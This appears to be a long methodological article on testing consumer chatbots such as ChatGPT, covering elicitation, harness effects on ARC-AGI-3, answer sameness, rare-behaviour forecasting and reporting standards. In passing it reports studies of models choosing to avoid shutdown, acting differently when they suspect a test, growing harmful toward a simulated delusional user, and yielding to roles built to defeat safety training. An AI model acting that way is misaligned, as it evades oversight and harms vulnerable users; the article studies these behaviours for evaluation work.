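Most informal tests consist of one question in a new chat. Many real conversations are longer, and GPT-4o's replies to a simulated delusional user in the app grew more harmful as the conversation went on. Length also matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In June 2026, this limit for GPT-5.5 Instant was about 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro.

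GPT-5.3's health answers in the app averaged 377 words, or roughly 500 tokens. If each question adds 50 tokens, a free conversation reaches the limit after about 29 exchanges, or sooner because hidden instructions and saved notes also use tokens. A Plus conversation would last about twice as long. After that, the app has to drop or shorten some of the text. If someone mentions a heart condition at the start of a long chat and asks about a blood pressure tablet near the end, the first message might no longer be available to the free model, but it would still be available to the same model on the Pro plan. A test with one question can't detect this difference.

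### How people ask

The wording of the question may matter more than any of these settings. Testers tend to write clear questions with all the relevant facts, while patients often don't know which facts are relevant. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford measured the consequences in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

Researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use their usual methods. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the three models.

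| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better on either measure than people without one. The models could evidently name the conditions, but much of that information didn't reach participants' final answers. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't include it.

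Pasting a complete case description into ChatGPT is close to the "models alone" test, even with every setting at its default. The result could be a fair measure of the model's medical knowledge and still overstate by sixty percentage points how often members of the public would identify the right condition with its help. Having another AI model play the patient doesn't solve this, because Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the problems real people had.

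The participants were acting out written cases, so they may have been less careful, or less able to answer follow-up questions, than people worried about their own health. GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, and later models may draw out more of the missing details, as GPT-5.3 often did in the app. That could reduce the gap considerably, but only a new trial with real people would show by how much.

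## What part of the model's range does a default-settings test leave out?

The people in the Oxford medical trial got far less help from the chatbots than the chatbots could give. Someone who tests an app at its default settings can similarly underestimate what the model can do.

### Failure is weak evidence of inability

A chatbot that fails a puzzle at its Instant setting may solve it with more reasoning, a clearer question or an extra tool. Elicitation means finding the prompts, settings and tools that reveal what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, does this when it tests models for dangerous abilities. A tester who skips elicitation may report that a model can't do something a determined user could get it to do.

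AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists the usual elicitation techniques. Testers can ask the model to break a task into steps, give it tools such as a Python interpreter, or have it make several attempts and pick the best. They can also put the model inside a scaffold, a program that takes it through repeated rounds of work and revision. According to AISI, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

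Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase a model's chance of solving a problem. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A tester who asks only once will see a failure four times out of five, and may conclude that the model can't solve the problem. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is fairly easy for a computer program that either runs or crashes and much harder for a diagnosis.

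### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. To play, a model needs a harness, software that shows it each new screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it sees again. A chat app's layers do a similar job in a conversation.

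In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, gives the scores for both at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
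| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. It is fairer to compare the scores at max effort, 62.7% and 98.6%, which differ by about 36 points because of the harness. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter, so a tester who measured the effect of effort with only one harness would have badly misjudged it for the other.

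OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this kind of memory matters. In July, the company examined how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

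OpenAI has an interest in conditions that raise its scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that the two settings help. OpenAI says that ChatGPT already uses both, so in this respect the app's defaults were closer to the model's best performance than the official benchmark was. The two settings would make little difference to a single question in a new chat, where there is no earlier work to remember.

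According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Many reports mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology site TNW, admits that the site's own launch coverage did the same, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

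### How hard a tester should try

Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so testers need some idea of when to stop. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, offers an early draft of elicitation guidelines that it hopes will help with any test of what models can do. Under these guidelines, testers look for failures that would be easy to fix, and fix them before judging the model. For example, if a model had worked out the right dose but put it where the scoring software couldn't find it, the tester would correct the format and rerun the test.

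METR hopes a small, experienced team could do this within a month, which is far more work than most informal tests involve. The result can still be too low if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure, or too high if testers excuse genuine failures. If someone keeps giving hints until the chatbot solves a puzzle, the result probably reflects that person's ability to solve it.

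The right amount of elicitation also depends on whose use of the model the tester wants to predict. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Ordinary users differ in the same ways, so a failure at default settings could be a good prediction for a patient with a phone but a poor one for a hospital that builds its own scaffold.

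### Why repeated answers are so alike

Repeating an open-ended request in new chats often produces the same idea each time, so it can fail to show what else a model might say. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same pun about a coffee that got mugged.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this sameness on a large scale. They took 100 open-ended requests adapted from real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. A separate program turned every answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents its meaning. The researchers then compared pairs of embeddings *a* and *b* using cosine similarity:

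cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where embeddings that point in the same direction score 1 and embeddings at right angles score 0. Different models' answers were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

These numbers probably make the models' ideas look less varied than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which averaged between 0.1 and 0.2, though they describe this as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer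 and colleagues instead paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

Some real sameness remains after this correction. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. We don't know whether people's answers would vary more, because neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of their paid participants had used AI to write their answers.

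The two papers also differ on how models respond to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters of answers, in which time is a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label the comparisons in 2,150 answers that the original team had shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. A tester who drew ten of these answers at random would have a 63% chance of seeing no mention of a thief. The tester could easily conclude that the models use only one metaphor for time, although they produce others at low probability.

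### Getting the other answers out

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the sameness to the people who rate answers during training. People tend to prefer familiar text, so they favour the more typical of two equally good answers. They found that in 6,874 pairs of answers judged equally correct, raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful.

Let *p* be the probability of an answer before this stage of training. Among equally good answers, the probability afterwards is proportional to

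*p*^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Here *α* is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. If *α* is twice *β*, then *γ* is 3. Three equally good jokes with initial probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. This change has the same form as lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers and is built into the weights.

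Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argue instead that the form of the penalty makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either, the training makes less common answers rarer without removing them.

To bring those answers out, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers at once, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five answers without probabilities. The researchers collected 30 answers to each prompt by each method. The diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity, so higher means more varied:

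| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five answers | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

For jokes, nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from asking for five jokes. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of the stories at 3.06 for a list with probabilities, 2.76 for a list without them, and 2.74 for single answers.

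*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the probabilities helped little or not at all when the aim was to cover as many answers to simple questions as possible. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8% when the prompt simply requested many answers and 87.2% with the probabilities added. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Asking for several answers at once is therefore the better-supported part of the method, and anyone can do it in a chat app.

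Rewording the request can also make answers less uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, and in one version told them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With that instruction, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the new wording may mostly have made existing alternatives more common. Raising the temperature helps less, because it adds more incoherence than novelty, according to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026).

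*PRISM* (2026) notes that when repeated samples keep returning to the same outputs, rare but stronger ones become harder to find. A tester who wants a model's best slogan may do better to ask for twenty slogans at once than to repeat the same request for a single slogan twenty times.

### What a hundred clean answers rule out

Suppose a tester asks a hundred questions and sees no dangerous advice. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

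(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if a model gives 100 clean answers, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3%, or one in 33. After 1,000 clean answers, it could be as high as 0.3%. These limits apply only to the kind of question asked.

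Rare behaviour can still affect many people. If a model does something once in 10,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 trials is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. But it would happen about 100,000 times in a billion answers, and ChatGPT probably produces that many in well under a week.

### Forecasting what a small test cannot show

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, present a way to estimate the risk of rare behaviours from fewer questions. Their method, developed mostly by researchers at Anthropic, starts by measuring how likely each question is to produce the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Two questions with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million will probably both look safe after ten answers each, but the first is a thousand times more likely to produce the behaviour.

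The researchers then look at the riskiest questions in the sample. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches. They found that it often follows the pattern

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants estimated from the ten riskiest questions. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *Q* shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 2.25 for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last question would have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%, twenty times that of the worst question in the test.

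In tests of dangerous requests, the method used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but much too rough for claiming that a rate is below a legal limit. Across these tests, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

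The method can also forecast across settings. The researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one bad option, such as avoiding being shut down. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of the bad option across up to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

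The forecast assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the questions people will later ask. It may no longer apply if users find new uses for the model or change their questions in response to its refusals. It also assumes that the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold, and a fit to only ten questions can vary a lot between samples. The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in questions, so extending them to billions is a further guess.

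Someone typing into an app could hardly use the method. Most of the experiments relied on probabilities calculated inside the model, which apps don't show. In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or at least a million in total.

### Range and frequency are different results

Many of these extremes may matter little to ordinary users. If a behaviour appears only under settings that almost nobody chooses, a default-settings test that misses it still describes most people's experience correctly. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that searching for the worst possible prompt can turn up behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice.

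The expected number of cases is

*N* × *w*(*s*) × *r*(*s*)

where *N* is the number of answers, *w*(*s*) is the share given under settings *s*, and *r*(*s*) is the rate of the behaviour under those settings. Suppose a strange custom instruction produces dangerous advice 20% of the time, but only one answer in a million involves it. In a billion answers, that makes 200 cases. A fault that affects one in 10,000 answers at the default settings would cause about 100,000, even though its rate looks negligible beside 20%.

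Testers should report how often a behaviour occurs under unusual settings separately from how often people use those settings. When Lu and colleagues assigned roles designed to defeat safety training, most of the answers were harmful, compared with less than 5% without a role. Reporting only the higher figure would mislead ordinary users, but a regulator who wants to know what the model can be made to do would be misled without it.

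Even a low frequency can be worrying. Two hundred cases may be too many if each could kill someone, and people who want the behaviour will look for the settings that produce it. The share *w*(*s*) can also change while the model stays the same. If a popular video recommended that custom instruction and its use rose to one answer in 10,000, the 200 cases would become 20,000.

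## How should a test be designed so that its result can be generalised?

A tester should write down the claim before choosing any questions or settings, because different claims need different tests. To claim that free ChatGPT users rarely get dangerous advice about blood pressure tablets, the tester has to measure how often such advice occurs in conversations like theirs. To claim that the Think button makes the advice rarer, the tester has to ask the same questions with the button on and off. If the claim is only that the model can give such advice, one well-documented example is enough.

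### Sampling what users get

Recruiting users, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did, is the most direct way to study their experience, because their accounts already contain real memories and saved instructions. New accounts on each plan are easier to manage but suit factual questions better than personal advice.

The questions should come from real people as well. Pu and colleagues left out patients' questions that addressed a doctor, to get closer to what people ask a chatbot. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (2026) used 15 entries from Google Trends. According to the paper, these were not a random sample, so its statistical results apply only to those 15.

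WildChat is a much larger source, with a million conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that about two thirds of the conversations they sampled from it had only one or two user messages. A single question in a new chat is therefore less artificial than it may seem, but a test of only single questions misses longer conversations.

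### Averaging over settings

For a behaviour with rate *r*(*s*), and with the shares *w*(*s*) counted in messages, the weighted average from the opening section is

*R* = Σ *w*(*s*) × *r*(*s*)

Suppose an app gives a certain kind of bad advice in 8% of answers without reasoning and 3% of answers with it. If 7% of messages use reasoning, the overall rate is 0.93 × 8% + 0.07 × 3%, or 7.65%. If 24% use it, the rate is 6.8%. Altman gave 7% and 24% as the shares of free and Plus users, respectively, who used reasoning just after the launch of GPT-5. This example treats them as shares of messages.

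The tester should report the range of 3% to 8% alongside the average. Users get bad advice 3% of the time if they always use reasoning and 8% of the time if they never use it, so the average isn't accurate for either group.

A tester who doesn't know the shares can still work out which shares would meet a given limit. If *u* is the share of messages that use reasoning, the overall rate in percent is 8 − 5*u*. This is below a limit of 10% for any *u*, but it meets a limit of 5% only if at least 60% of messages use reasoning, which is hard to believe for free users in 2025 given Altman's figures.

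This calculation assumes that people ask the same kinds of questions in both modes, but they may well save reasoning for harder questions. If the rate on those is 10% even with reasoning on, and reasoning accounts for 7% of messages, the overall rate is 8.14%, which is outside the range measured on ordinary questions. Ideally, the tester would sample questions separately for each mode.

The purpose of the test also determines how to divide the messages between modes. For the most precise average, the number of messages in each mode should be proportional to

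*w*(*s*) × √(*r*(*s*)(1 − *r*(*s*)))

If 7% of messages use reasoning, a test of 1,000 messages estimates the average most precisely with about 955 messages without reasoning and 45 with it. The standard error of the average is then 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for an even split. But with only 45 reasoning messages, the 3% rate for reasoning has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too imprecise to be much use on its own. A tester who also wants to report the range should divide the messages more evenly.

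### Isolating the effect of a setting

To measure what a setting does, the tester should ask the same questions with it on and off. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that success rates vary by 30 points from one question to another, and that the tester asks 100 questions five times each in each mode. Using the same questions in both modes, rather than different ones, reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.8 points to 2.2, provided the setting has a similar effect on all of them.

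Testers should also submit each question in both modes at almost the same time, as Wang and colleagues did with the app and the API. A tester who runs all the Instant questions on Monday and all the High questions on Thursday can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of an update on Wednesday. Wang and colleagues also rotated the five runs among several accounts, so that one unusual account would have less influence on the result.

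Changing one setting at a time shows what each does while the others stay at their defaults. It doesn't show what happens when two change together. For two settings A and B, the tester can measure the interaction as

[*m*(A and B) − *m*(B only)] − [*m*(A only) − *m*(neither)]

An interaction of zero means that A has the same effect with or without B. In GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, raising reasoning effort from low to max added 45.2 points with the Standard harness but only 0.6 with the Provider Adapter, so the interaction between effort and harness is −44.6 points. A tester who started from low effort and the Standard harness and changed one setting at a time would have measured two large gains and wrongly expected them to add up.

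The number of messages needed to test every combination of settings grows quickly. Four settings with two options each have 16 combinations, so asking 100 questions five times under each would take 8,000 messages. A smaller test could cover each setting alone, then only the combinations that many people use or that seem likely to be harmful. For example, it might be worth testing memory together with a request for short answers on medical questions, because a saved note about a heart condition could influence the advice while the request for brevity removes the warning about the condition.

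### Searching for extremes

A search for a model's best or worst behaviour doesn't need a representative sample, but readers need to know how hard the tester searched. Harmful advice that appears on the third attempt with an ordinary question is more worrying than the same advice that appears only after two specialists have tried 4,000 prompts over a fortnight. Readers need the same details to interpret a search that finds nothing.

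Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's results a good deal. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which asking a model to "calculate" a category for a liver scan gave substantially different results from asking it to "determine" the category. If a tester tries many wordings and reports the best, some of the apparent success will be luck. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 60%, and the tester tries each on a different set of 50 questions. The best will score about 73% on average.

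Testers should choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another. Park and colleagues add that someone who has seen the final questions may write prompts that happen to suit them, even without reusing any question directly.

### What a report should record

For the test of the tablet question in the opening section, a full record might read: "ChatGPT website, Free plan, London, 5 November 2026; model labelled GPT-6 Luna, Instant; new account with no memories or saved instructions; web search available; company's system prompt unknown; ten runs, each in a new chat; one pharmacist scored every answer against a written standard." A record this short would let another tester repeat most of the test.

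Two reporting checklists for medical studies cover much of this information. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, which has 12 items divided into 39 parts. More than 500 people, including doctors, AI researchers and journal editors, rated the candidate items, and a panel of 48 chose the final list. Park and colleagues updated the other checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, to include APIs and models that researchers run themselves.

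| Detail | CHART | MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| App or API | Yes | Yes, with the reason for the choice |
| Subscription plan | No | No |
| Date | Day, month and year, with city and country | Date of access |
| Model name and version | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning mode | No | No |
| Tools such as web search | No | Partly, as an addition to the model |
| Memory | No, only whether each question had its own chat | Yes, when known |
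| System prompt | No | Yes, when known |
| Number of runs | Partly, under sample size | Yes |
| Scoring | Yes, including who scored and whether they knew which chatbot they were scoring | Only how to combine repeated answers |
| Full text of the answers | Yes | No |

The missing plan and reasoning mode are serious gaps for a test of ChatGPT in late 2026, because the plan now determines the model and the mode can change the result by many points. CHART's panel last met on 2 September 2024, before chat apps commonly offered a choice of reasoning modes. The organisers planned to consider changes every six months until 2026, so they may still add both. Mese, Akinci and Kocak (2026) have since published a third medical standard, REFINE, which also covers AI models for imaging.

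Park and colleagues also advise against chat apps for most accuracy tests. They prefer the API for separate questions because earlier messages in a chat can influence later answers, and because companies can change an app's hidden features without notice. A tester can avoid the first problem by opening a new chat for each question. The second is a good reason to use the API to measure a model's medical knowledge, but someone who wants to know what patients are reading has to test those hidden features too.

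Many studies omit even the basic details. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology papers published between late November 2022 and the end of 2024:

| Detail | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Exact version | 27.6% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Whether they used an API | 25.2% |
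| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

Suh and colleagues found no clear improvement after a major checklist appeared in July 2024, and the share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But the comparison ended only five months later, and researchers had probably finished many of the later papers before they could have read the checklist, so this is weak evidence that checklists fail.

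Some newer studies describe their scope more carefully. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026), which followed CHART, limits its findings to the public products' output during a set period and makes no claim about the models behind them. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026) compared five chatbots on 61 questions about a common infection over five days. Their scores differed, but the paper avoids ranking them and recommends that future studies repeat each question and run the chatbots at the same time or in random order.

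*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends saving the questions and answers when studying commercial models that keep changing, so that readers can still interpret the findings after the model is gone. It also recommends stating when a company doesn't guarantee that the version will stay the same during a study. Studies of chat apps will nearly always need to include this statement.

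### Why outsiders struggle to test apps

A careful test of a chat app takes a long time. The nine tests in the audit by Wang and colleagues required 7,290 messages for each system. The researchers sent no more than 150 messages every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' servers or triggering their defences against bots. At that rate, this takes about six days of continuous running, and copying the messages by hand would take longer.

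Automation also carries a legal risk. Wang and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of the apps, even for research. They published their software, with guidance on complying with the terms and the law, so that others could repeat the audit. A university's lawyers might still refuse permission.

The API avoids these problems but does not fully reproduce the app. Pu and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require companies offering health advice to the public to give researchers an API that matches the consumer product. Researchers could then test memory and connected health records on a large scale. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend urgent care for a blood clot in the lung. The allegation is unproven, and outside researchers have no good way to recreate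 the conditions it describes.

Wang and colleagues want researchers to be able to change individual layers of the app, such as routing, memory or the rules for using tools. Researchers could then find out whether a worse answer came from a new model, a revised instruction or both. An exact copy of the app would show how often bad advice occurs, but researchers might not be able to find the cause without control over the layers.

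Both proposals depend on the company providing an honest and accurate copy. Wang and colleagues cite research on the data access that Meta and TikTok give researchers under EU law, and warn that the data a platform provides may not match what its users see. Researchers would still need to check the copy by asking some of the same questions in the ordinary app.

### Testing models on real conversations

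Companies can study real conversations directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next answer, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers measure the same behaviours in real use and compare the results with their forecasts.

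A random sample of messages includes topics and conversation lengths in the right proportions, so testers don't have to estimate those proportions separately. It also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, which sometimes changes their behaviour. When the models answered real messages in the simulation, they showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use, and far less often than in conventional safety tests.

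The simulation predicted the direction of large changes fairly well. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in 7 of 13. However, the simulation's predictions of GPT-5.4's exact rates were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

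Williams and colleagues made their worst forecasting error on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web search tool as a calculator. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, more than to changes in what users asked. If OpenAI's own staff can't fully reproduce ChatGPT, a researcher API that does so may be harder to build than the proposal by Pu and colleagues suggests.

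The study's sample also leaves out much of ChatGPT's use. It includes only the Thinking models, so its rates don't describe free users who stay on Instant. It also excludes business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well have more sensitive conversations.

Outsiders can't check the conversations, the grading or the real rates, because OpenAI publishes only totals and averages. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and report that one failed, which makes the results more credible. But they changed their method after GPT-5.4 was released and only then fixed their forecasts for it, though they hadn't yet looked at the real rates. OpenAI says the technique could estimate any property of a model in use, which would include ordinary factual accuracy.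 The company could also publish the share of messages in each mode and the error rate for each, without releasing any conversations. Outsiders could then calculate the weighted average.

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested whether WildChat could replace the private conversations. They had five OpenAI models write new answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. For three recent models, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. They are accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to show that a rate is below 5% when the estimate is 4%. Errors were much larger for behaviours linked to tools and long tasks, which hardly appear in conversations from 2023 and 2024.

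An outside researcher using the API would probably get less accurate results than Sheahan and Carroll, who ran the models with the safety systems that surround them in ChatGPT. The API doesn't include all of those systems. The researcher could run the conversations through the app instead, but at 150 messages every three hours, 100,000 messages would take 83 days. ChatGPT's free default model has lasted 71 days on average, so it would probably change before the test was finished.
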